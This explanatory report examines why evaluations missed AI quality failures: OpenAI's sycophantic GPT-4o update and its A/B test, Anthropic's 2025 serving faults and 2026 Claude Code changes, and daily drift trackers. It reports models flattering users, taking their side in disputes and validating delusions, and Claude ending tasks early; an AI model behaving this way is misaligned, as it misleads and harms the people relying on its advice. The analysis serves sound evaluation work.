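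The best current evidence about personal advice comes from experiments at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of them had already appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title. In the two scenario experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster at fault, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

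The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed the average answers, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Scenario, tone varied | Scenario, stated author varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

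Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher and trusted their source more, although those replies made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. A warm or machine-like tone made no significant difference to how they judged the dispute. Neither did telling them that a human or an AI had written the reply. Some participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

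The live chat was in effect an A/B test. If the researchers had recorded only the quality ratings and the intention to return, the sycophantic version would have won. They detected the harm because they also asked what people planned to do about the conflict.

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies, because readers often took those as approval. The results may therefore overstate how much people reward slightly softer criticism. The experiments also measured intentions rather than later actions, and the participants may not represent people in other countries.

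Other data suggest that the preference for agreement is weaker across ordinary requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between answers. For each, they calculated how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used and 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, which gathers choices from people in five countries, it was only 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

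However, the preference could be much stronger in disputes like those Cheng and colleagues studied. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are probably most like the people who rate ChatGPT's replies. An average over all requests can therefore make the preference look harmless even if it is strong in the conversations where bad advice matters most.

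Training can amplify even a weak preference because it repeatedly rewards whatever raises the score, but it does not always do so. When Sharma and colleagues used the model of human preferences behind Claude 2 to select answers and to train a language model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### Two faults in the A/B test

The A/B test recorded whether users liked the replies, but OpenAI needed to know whether the replies were good for them. In its first account, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Some people change their minds about advice after acting on it, as later happened with Claude conversations that users had rated highly. Adding more users to the test would have made the misleading result look more certain without removing the bias toward agreement.

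The test was also not independent of the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for the kind of answers that earn a thumbs-up, then treated favorable reactions, including thumbs-ups, as evidence that the model had improved. Such training should raise ratings whether it makes answers more useful or only more pleasing, so OpenAI could not tell from higher ratings which it had done.

These faults need different remedies. If OpenAI had left thumbs ratings out of training, the A/B test would have been more independent, but users might still have preferred a model that had become flattering for another reason, such as better memory. If it had replaced the ratings with a direct measure of sycophancy, the test would have measured the right thing, but training the model on that measure would have made the test less independent again.

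### Was one missing test the whole problem?

The case also supports a more favorable view of output-based evaluation. Public use exposed the problem within days, OpenAI reversed the update, and the obvious gap was the lack of a sycophancy test. Such a test also evaluates outputs, so the failure does not show that output-based tests in general cannot detect flattery. Sharma and colleagues had already published a set of sycophancy tests in 2023.

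It is uncertain whether those tests would have caught this update. They measured, for example, whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, or praised an argument more if the user liked it. Cheng and colleagues point out that tests of agreement with explicit claims can miss approval of the user's actions and self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a model can tell them what they want to hear by disagreeing. Sycophancy also varies by topic. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis from 2026 that found sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both exceptions to the general pattern. A test made up mostly of factual questions could miss most of this. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and that fully addressing it would require more substantial changes to how companies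 develop and train models.

Public complaints can also reveal a problem that does not show in average ratings. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand had found the new version disturbing, that would have been 500,000 people, enough for a loud public reaction even if most users were pleased. OpenAI has not said whether average ratings fell after the full rollout, so the complaints and the A/B test may both have been accurate.

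The public, though, had noticed a sudden change. The version that OpenAI restored was more balanced, but GPT-4o remained sycophantic compared with its successor. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI had intended to retire it in August 2025. A model that is consistently flattering, or gradually becomes so, may never produce a contrast like the one that led to the complaints in April 2025.

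When a company relies on users to find a fault, it also exposes them to that fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a New York Times investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The summary covers overly agreeable models in general, so these figures do not measure the harm done by the April update.

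### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

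The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's August 2025 report on the model's safety testing, describes such tests. OpenAI gave the models fixed messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paid users. These A/B tests measured the model's behavior directly, which the April test had not done.

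The tests may still not have been independent of training, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it used the same grader for both. If it did, the model could have learned to avoid flattery the grader recognizes while keeping subtler forms, and grading real conversations would not necessarily reveal them. Kirgis and colleagues' website tests offer weak outside evidence that sycophancy fell.

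OpenAI's later system cards give less information about sycophancy. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, has no section on it among its safety tests. Neither the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, nor *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August updates to ChatGPT's models, lists one in its contents. The model-safety and health sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, do not report a sycophancy score either. All four cards report tests of emotional reliance, which is related but different, since a model can praise a bad business plan without encouraging the user to depend on the model. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests without publishing them, or count flattery under another heading, such as the July card's forecast of misaligned behavior, which is based on replaying real ChatGPT conversations.

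The August 2026 card also reports a new conflict between test results. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's safety policy fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Unlike the A/B test of April 2025, these experiments measured undesirable replies rather than user approval, but they could still have missed an increase in undesirable replies that are rare in ordinary use.

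## Two declines in Claude that internal tests did not catch, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's Claude got worse for some users in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Unlike in the GPT-4o update, the weights behind each model name stayed the same. Faults in the serving software caused the first decline, and changes to the harness of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, caused at least part of the second. Both times, users complained for weeks before Anthropic identified the causes.

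### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published on September 17, 2025, traces the first decline to three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Period | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray foreign characters, obvious errors in code |
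| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable next word sometimes unavailable |

The first fault was a routing error that began on August 5. It sent some short requests for Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic does not explain why the long-input servers gave worse answers to short requests.

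The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization meant to speed up choosing the next token occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The compiler fault had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. Before choosing a token, the software discards very unlikely candidates, so it has to find the most probable ones. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so many chips have to compare their results. The error appeared to come from rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to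 32 bits. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable.

In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate method the software used to find the top tokens quickly. This method should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results and lost the top token again.

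The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method and accepted a slight loss of speed.

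### Large losses for a few users

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the new version themselves and release it to a small group first. The company admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" and that it had relied too much on noisy ones. For the routing fault, simple arithmetic shows why:

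average loss = share of requests affected × loss on those requests

Suppose that misrouted answers fail 20 percentage points more often than others. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average failure rate rises by 0.16 points, far less than the 1.45-point standard error of a 70% score on 1,000 questions. To detect such a rise reliably with separate question sets, Anthropic would have needed about 1.3 million questions before the fault and another 1.3 million after it.

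Testing the two kinds of server separately would have made the fault far easier to find. If one kind answered 70% of questions correctly and the other 50%, sending about 90 questions to each would usually reveal the difference. In this example, an ordinary test of outputs could have found the fault if someone had thought to compare the servers. A benchmark run on correctly configured test servers would have missed it, however many questions it contained.

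Sticky routing made users' experiences more uneven, because once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. In the example, a user routed this way loses 20 points on most of a conversation, 125 times the average loss, while nearly everyone else notices nothing.

Even so, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of requests because people use the product repeatedly. If the first request of a session decides where the rest go, a user has a 30% chance of being misrouted at least once after about 45 sessions at the 0.8% rate, or after about two sessions at the 16% rate. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on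 Google's.

Another reason Anthropic gives for its tests showing little is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark usually checks whether the finished program works. If a bad reply midway through a task causes an error that Claude then repairs, the task still counts as a success, though a user watching would have seen the mistake and waited longer.

User reports were a better signal, but they were hard to interpret. They began in early August, when Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. They spiked on August 29, and the company did not immediately connect the spike with that day's routine change. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so together the symptoms looked like random deterioration. Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by restricting engineers' access to conversations, especially those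 that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often could not examine the replies people were complaining about.

Anthropic's first public admission covered only part of the problem. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours in late August. Willison found this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), first describes the routing fault on September 9, 35 days after the fault began.

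### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 23, 2026, attributes the second decline to three changes to Claude Code rather than to the serving software. Some of these changes also affected two related products. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark that queried the models directly would not have detected the decline.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Result of checks before release |
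|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Slightly lower quality, which Anthropic accepted |
| Deletion of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster return to idle sessions | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter replies | No decline in the evaluations used |

Effort is a setting that determines how much work Claude puts into a request. It affects how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes, as well as how long it reasons (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic changed the default from high to medium.

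The tests detected this loss of quality as a slight decline, along with much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the exchange worthwhile. But an average over mostly ordinary tasks is a poor measure of quality for people who use the product mainly for difficult ones. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

Claude Code announced the new default in a dialog box, and Anthropic later made the setting more prominent, but most users kept medium effort, though not necessarily because they were content with it. One user told Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, that they had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost about a day of work. Individual subscribers may also have waited longer than other customers for the reversal. Anthropic dates it to April 7, but according to VentureBeat, Claude Code's changelog for that day lists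 only API, cloud, Team and Enterprise customers.

The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in each new request, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers store the processed text temporarily in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause the cache expires, and the servers must process the whole conversation again. To reduce this cost, Anthropic wanted Claude Code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour.

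Instead, Claude Code deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message during an action, Claude Code deleted reasoning from the current turn too. The model still had a record of its actions but not the reasoning behind them, and it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

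The code had passed human and automated review, as well as several kinds of automated test. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, whereas a benchmark normally starts a fresh session and runs without a break. Such idle sessions were routine for some customers, though Anthropic considered them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

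Anthropic's staff used Claude Code constantly, but many ran an internal build with features under test. An internal-only experiment with message queues made the fault hard to reproduce. A separate change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public build. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

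The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, a new model, tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

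Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give its size, so the 3% figure is hard to judge. A drop of three points is close to the limit of what a 1,000-question comparison can reliably detect, and anyone running many evaluations should expect an occasional drop by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both answered the same questions, so the results are not fully independent. Removing one line had little downside, so Anthropic did not need certainty before acting.

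### An AMD team's session logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from a team at the chipmaker AMD. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in its AI group, complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that nobody could trust Claude Code with complex engineering. She based the complaint on logs from her collaborator Ben Vanik, who published an analysis of them as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis at his request. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command) from January 30 to April 1.

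| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals of reasoning per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures come from real projects and describe how Claude worked, which a benchmark that checks only finished programs would miss. If Claude edits a file without reading it first, the edit is more likely to break the surrounding code or duplicate something that already exists. But the table has no direct measure of whether the code was correct.

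The dates fit Anthropic's explanation poorly. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The second change came in the last week of the logs, and the third came after they ended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. The symptoms do resemble the effects of those causes, and lower effort would reduce file reading, but that change came too late to explain a decline that began in February.

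Replying to Laurenzo, Cherny mentioned an earlier change that is not in the postmortem. On February 9, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its reasoning on each turn. That date matches the start of the decline better than the changes in the postmortem do. The logs also support this timing. Anthropic attaches a coded signature to each block of reasoning, and where Vanik could see both, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97). The analysis estimates from the signatures that the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month.

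Some direct evidence points to a problem with adaptive thinking. Cherny later read five transcripts that a user had submitted and confirmed that every request had used high effort. On the turns where Claude invented facts, such as a version number, it had produced no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking allotted too little reasoning to some turns and suggested switching it off. One user reported a great improvement after doing so, but another got the same poor results. The five transcripts were chosen because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how common the problem was.

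Adaptive thinking may not explain Vanik's logs either. In the Hacker News discussion of the complaint, he wrote that he had seen shallow reasoning with maximum effort and adaptive thinking disabled, though he did not say when he had used those settings. He believed Anthropic was secretly rationing reasoning when demand was high, which the company denies. In his analysis, he also blamed an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users in early March. Cherny replied that the update affected only the display. The estimates support Cherny, since the typical length of Claude's reasoning was about 560 characters just before the update and about 600 after it.

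A change in Vanik's own work is another possible explanation. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and the number of API requests rose 80-fold. The percentages in the table imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the third, so the baseline is a small sample of different work. Files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, before adaptive thinking arrived. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in February, so at least the first days of the logs come from an earlier model.

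Vanik's most widely repeated number is his least useful. He wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending a task early with phrases such as "good stopping point". The script intervened 173 times after March 8 and never before. But he added each phrase in response to an incident, so a count of zero before those incidents means little. The total is also uncertain, because the counts by category add up to 149 and the counts by day add up to 176.

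The logs therefore show a large change in how Claude worked for one team, but not what caused it. Running the same tasks under the old and new settings would have separated the effect of the product changes from the effect of changes in the workload.

### User complaints as an alarm

Users noticed both declines before Anthropic's tests detected them, but their complaints could not show what had gone wrong. In 2026, different changes affected different people at different times. Several experienced users in the Hacker News discussion had seen no decline. Two of them said they divided work into small steps, and one suggested a separate research stage made up for Claude's failure to read files first. Another commenter pointed to an independent daily test of Claude Code that showed no problem.

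A coincidence of timing made the cause harder to find. On March 26, the day Anthropic released the faulty change that deleted reasoning, it also announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at busy hours. If a user ran out early that week, either the fault or the new policy could have been the cause. Many people suspected that Anthropic was weakening Claude to save computing power, and the announcement made this more plausible without proving it.

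Poor outside tests added to the confusion. On April 12, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models invent facts, announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, VentureBeat reported. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had slipped from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one invented answer. Anthropic had also fixed two of the three problems before BridgeMind's announcement.

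The timing of the complaints did not closely match the timing of the faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described widespread anger on April 14, four days after the second fix and two days before the third change. Some people may have been describing earlier experiences or using an old version of the program. A cause that Anthropic had not identified, such as adaptive thinking, would produce the same pattern.

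Anthropic at first answered a narrower question than the one many users were asking. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that as late as April 16, the company acknowledged the lower effort setting but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason for it. The company could truthfully deny secretly weakening the model even though the product built on it had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit". Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, noted that roughly seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem.

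Specific reports were much more useful than general ones. Anthropic says that people who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find the 2026 faults. Submitted sessions also give engineers material to examine, which they often lacked in 2025. But this method depends on a person watching the work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in automated pipelines, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". By then the original mistake is harder to identify, and it may never be reported.

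### The remedies and later evidence

After the first decline, Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken serving software, continuous quality tests on the systems customers use, and tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters. Continuous tests on live systems might have caught the routing fault at its 16% peak, but catching it at 0.8% would still have required comparing servers rather than averaging over them.

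These measures may have helped. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the serving layer were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it needed weeks to find the serving faults. But better tests of the serving software could not reveal a fault in Claude Code itself.

After the second decline, the company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to test individual lines further. Changes that might reduce quality would get longer trials and a gradual release. These measures address the length limit directly. Wider staff use of the public build might not have exposed the deletion of reasoning, because the display change also hid that fault in most command-line sessions on that build.

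Anthropic also planned to improve its automated code review. When it gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code together with the related code from other repositories, the model found the error, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one known error, and the company doesn't report how many false alarms the same review would raise.

Public evidence about the later remedies is thin. InfoQ cites a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions remained after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases that user quotes, such as "short and concise", differ from the 25-word and 100-word limits, so they may belong to other instructions. Willison noted that Anthropic had cut the system prompt by 80% by July 2026, and that lists of prohibitions could reduce the quality of the latest models' work. A shorter prompt has fewer lines that might do harm, but its length doesn't show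 how well Anthropic tests them.

Automated review has taken on more of the work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of the product's code and that, according to the team, nobody has a complete mental picture of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The 2026 fault had passed several human and automated reviews, so the number of rounds does not prove that a change is safe. That fault arose where Claude Code, the API and the handling of reasoning interact, and a reviewer who saw only one of these parts could easily miss it.

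Complaints have continued. In a September 2026 Hacker News discussion, *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, one user said every model had started getting worse in late April or May, just after Anthropic had announced its fixes. Without repeated measurements, nobody can tell whether such a report describes a new fault or is another false alarm like those Willison mentioned in 2025.

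## Daily tests of Claude Opus 5.5: a suspected decline that measurement did not find

*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports an outside developer's daily tests of Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model that Anthropic released on September 22, 2026. The developer began testing on September 24 and detected no decline. The project, LiveNerf, was a response to a familiar pattern in which people praise a new model for a week or two, then complain that the company has quietly made it worse. The confirmed faults in Claude show that such complaints can be right, but people would probably complain even if every model stayed the same.

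### Why an unchanged model can seem to get worse

The best evidence for this skeptical view concerns rising standards. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and can pick a winner, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The study used only models with fixed versions. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

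Voters became harder to please, but they could still tell good answers from bad. When they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. The same voters grew harsher by 1.90 points a month, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Of the 18 models with the most usable data, 17 had a significant rise in rejections. Anyone who tracked only rejections would have concluded that these 17 unchanged models had declined. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu subtracted the trend they had measured on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

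Fading novelty may explain part of this rise. In a given month, people who had already voted at least ten times rejected both answers 2.56 points more often than people with less experience, although frequent voters may differ in other ways. Harder tasks seem to explain little of the rise. Controlling for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and it was still 1.30 points for easy English prompts. The data did not include the prompts, so the controls may have missed subtler changes in difficulty.

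Random variation can also look convincingly like a decline. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and someone gives it ten tasks a day. That person will see three or more failures on about 7% of days, and about three-quarters of such users will have at least one day like that in a month of 20 working days. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), for example, reports repeated runs of one task with GPT-4.1 over five days, with five failures on Monday and four on Wednesday. The researchers considered this normal given the failure rate in the other experiments.

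The evidence that complaints lead to more complaints is weaker. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user writes "I'm glad I'm not the only one who is experiencing this". Others report that the program hangs, which is a different problem from bad answers. Research on product reviews cited by Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that existing ratings affect whether people post their own. Neither the thread nor the research shows that reading complaints makes people see faults that aren't there. On Chatbot Arena, rumors about a particular model cannot explain the harsher votes, because voters did not know which models they were judging.

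Rising standards explain gradual disillusionment well, but they are a poor explanation for a wave of complaints that begins within days of an update. If the rejection rate rises by 1.71 percentage points a month, a voter who rejects one pair of answers in six would reject about one in four after six months, but would hardly notice a difference in a week. The Arena data end in August 2024 and do not show whether voters expected more or read more closely.

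### How to choose questions that can register a change

NinjaHawk screened 2,336 questions from difficult science, general knowledge and mathematics tests, asking Opus 5.5 each one four times. The model got about 93% right on its first attempt. It was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of the questions, and the final panel consisted of 78 on which its results varied.

The simplest statistical model used in educational testing explains this choice. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the amount that one answer reveals about a small change in ability is proportional to

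p(1 − p)

Multiplying a model's chance of getting a question right by its chance of getting it wrong gives 0.25 for a question it gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time. By this measure, one borderline question is as informative as about 25 easy ones. Many public benchmarks have run out of borderline questions. On *SvelteBench Visualization*, a leaderboard for a programming test, 39 entries are tied at 100%. *Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025) extends this idea by choosing questions to suit each model's ability, which reduced the noise in scores on MMLU.

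Screening selects some questions because the model scored low on them by chance, and those scores tend to rise when the questions are asked again. To avoid mistaking this rise for improvement, NinjaHawk took the baseline from the first ten days of daily tests instead of the screening results.

Selecting borderline questions also selects badly written ones, since a model may seem inconsistent when the answer key is wrong or the question has two defensible answers. Of the 80 questions NinjaHawk checked, eight appeared to have incorrect keys and about 30 were ambiguous. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged so that later scores would remain comparable with earlier ones. A question with a wrong key can still reveal a change in the model, but it may make an improvement look like a decline.

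### What the first 30 days rule out

Every day, LiveNerf sends the 78 questions and 12 control questions through the same version of Claude Code, with the same prompts, grading and harness settings. The table gives the results for the panel, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The changes are NinjaHawk's figures, which differ slightly from the results of subtracting the scores.

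| | Median output, tokens | Accuracy | Change from baseline (standard error) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 588 | 58.4% | Baseline | |
| Days 11–20 | 606 | 59.2% | +0.7 (1.8) | −2.8 to +4.2 |
| Days 21–30 | 594 | 57.1% | −1.5 (1.8) | −5.0 to +2.0 |

Each comparison could reliably detect a change of about 5 points, by the rule of 2.8 standard errors. NinjaHawk gives a larger figure, 6.6 points, partly because it requires 99% confidence before declaring a change. The results make a sustained drop of more than 5 points on this panel unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller decline or a small improvement.

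Five points on the panel is about four of the 78 questions, a much smaller change than five points on an ordinary benchmark. If the model's performance on the other questions stayed the same, its score on the full set of 2,336 would fall by less than 0.2 points. LiveNerf is therefore good evidence against a large general loss of ability at exam questions.

NinjaHawk tested whether the panel could detect known changes by lowering Claude's effort setting from high in one trial and replacing Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, in another.

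| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy, points (standard error) | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | −4.2 (3.9) | −26% |
| Low effort | −8.3 (4.5) | −62% |
| Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 (6.3) | About −23% |

None of these accuracy results would pass even the usual 5% threshold. However, the trials were noisier than the ten-day windows, with a standard error of 1.8 points. A true loss of 8.3 points would almost certainly show, but a loss of 4.2 points would pass the 5% threshold about two times in three and LiveNerf's stricter threshold only about 40% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5, so replacing it with the older model would be unlikely to save money. But if LiveNerf can't reliably distinguish the two models by accuracy, its steady score cannot rule out every substitution.

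Answer length was more revealing. Medium effort shortened answers by a quarter, whereas the median length in the daily tests stayed within about 3% of the baseline. This makes a hidden cut in effort of that size unlikely, though a provider could change a model without changing the length of its answers.

An even more sensitive method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning by requesting one token at a time, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and it does not show whether a change made the answers worse.

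Other daily trackers have produced mixed results. aistupidlevel.info (2026) found no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5 on tests of coding, reasoning and tool use over about 75 days. *GardenBench* (2026) recorded a slight dip in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on July 26 and 27, and two days later OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The dip may reflect a real change, but a slight dip in one model could easily be a coincidence. Trackers can also show false declines. *Did They Nerf Claude?*, which runs 50 science questions twice a day, removed 21 results because the account had reached its usage limit or the service had partly failed.

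### Faults that LiveNerf would miss

LiveNerf would probably have missed all three changes that Anthropic blamed for Claude Code's decline in spring 2026. Its tests use a fixed version of Claude Code, which would not have received the new system prompt or the code that deleted old reasoning. Its short exam questions also never leave a session idle long enough to trigger the deletion. If LiveNerf's fixed settings include effort, as its comparisons with "high" suggest, a lower default effort level would not have affected its results either. Keeping the version and settings fixed helps isolate changes in the model and the servers, but customers use the whole product, which Anthropic updates often.

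The panel is also poorly suited to detecting rare serving faults. The routing error of August 2025, at its initial rate of 0.8%, would have affected about six of the 780 answers in a ten-day window. Easy questions are better for detecting faults that ruin answers at random. If 1% of all answers were garbled, the panel's score would fall by about 0.6 points, well within the noise. On 2,000 questions that the model otherwise always gets right, the same fault would cause about 20 failures where there had been almost none.

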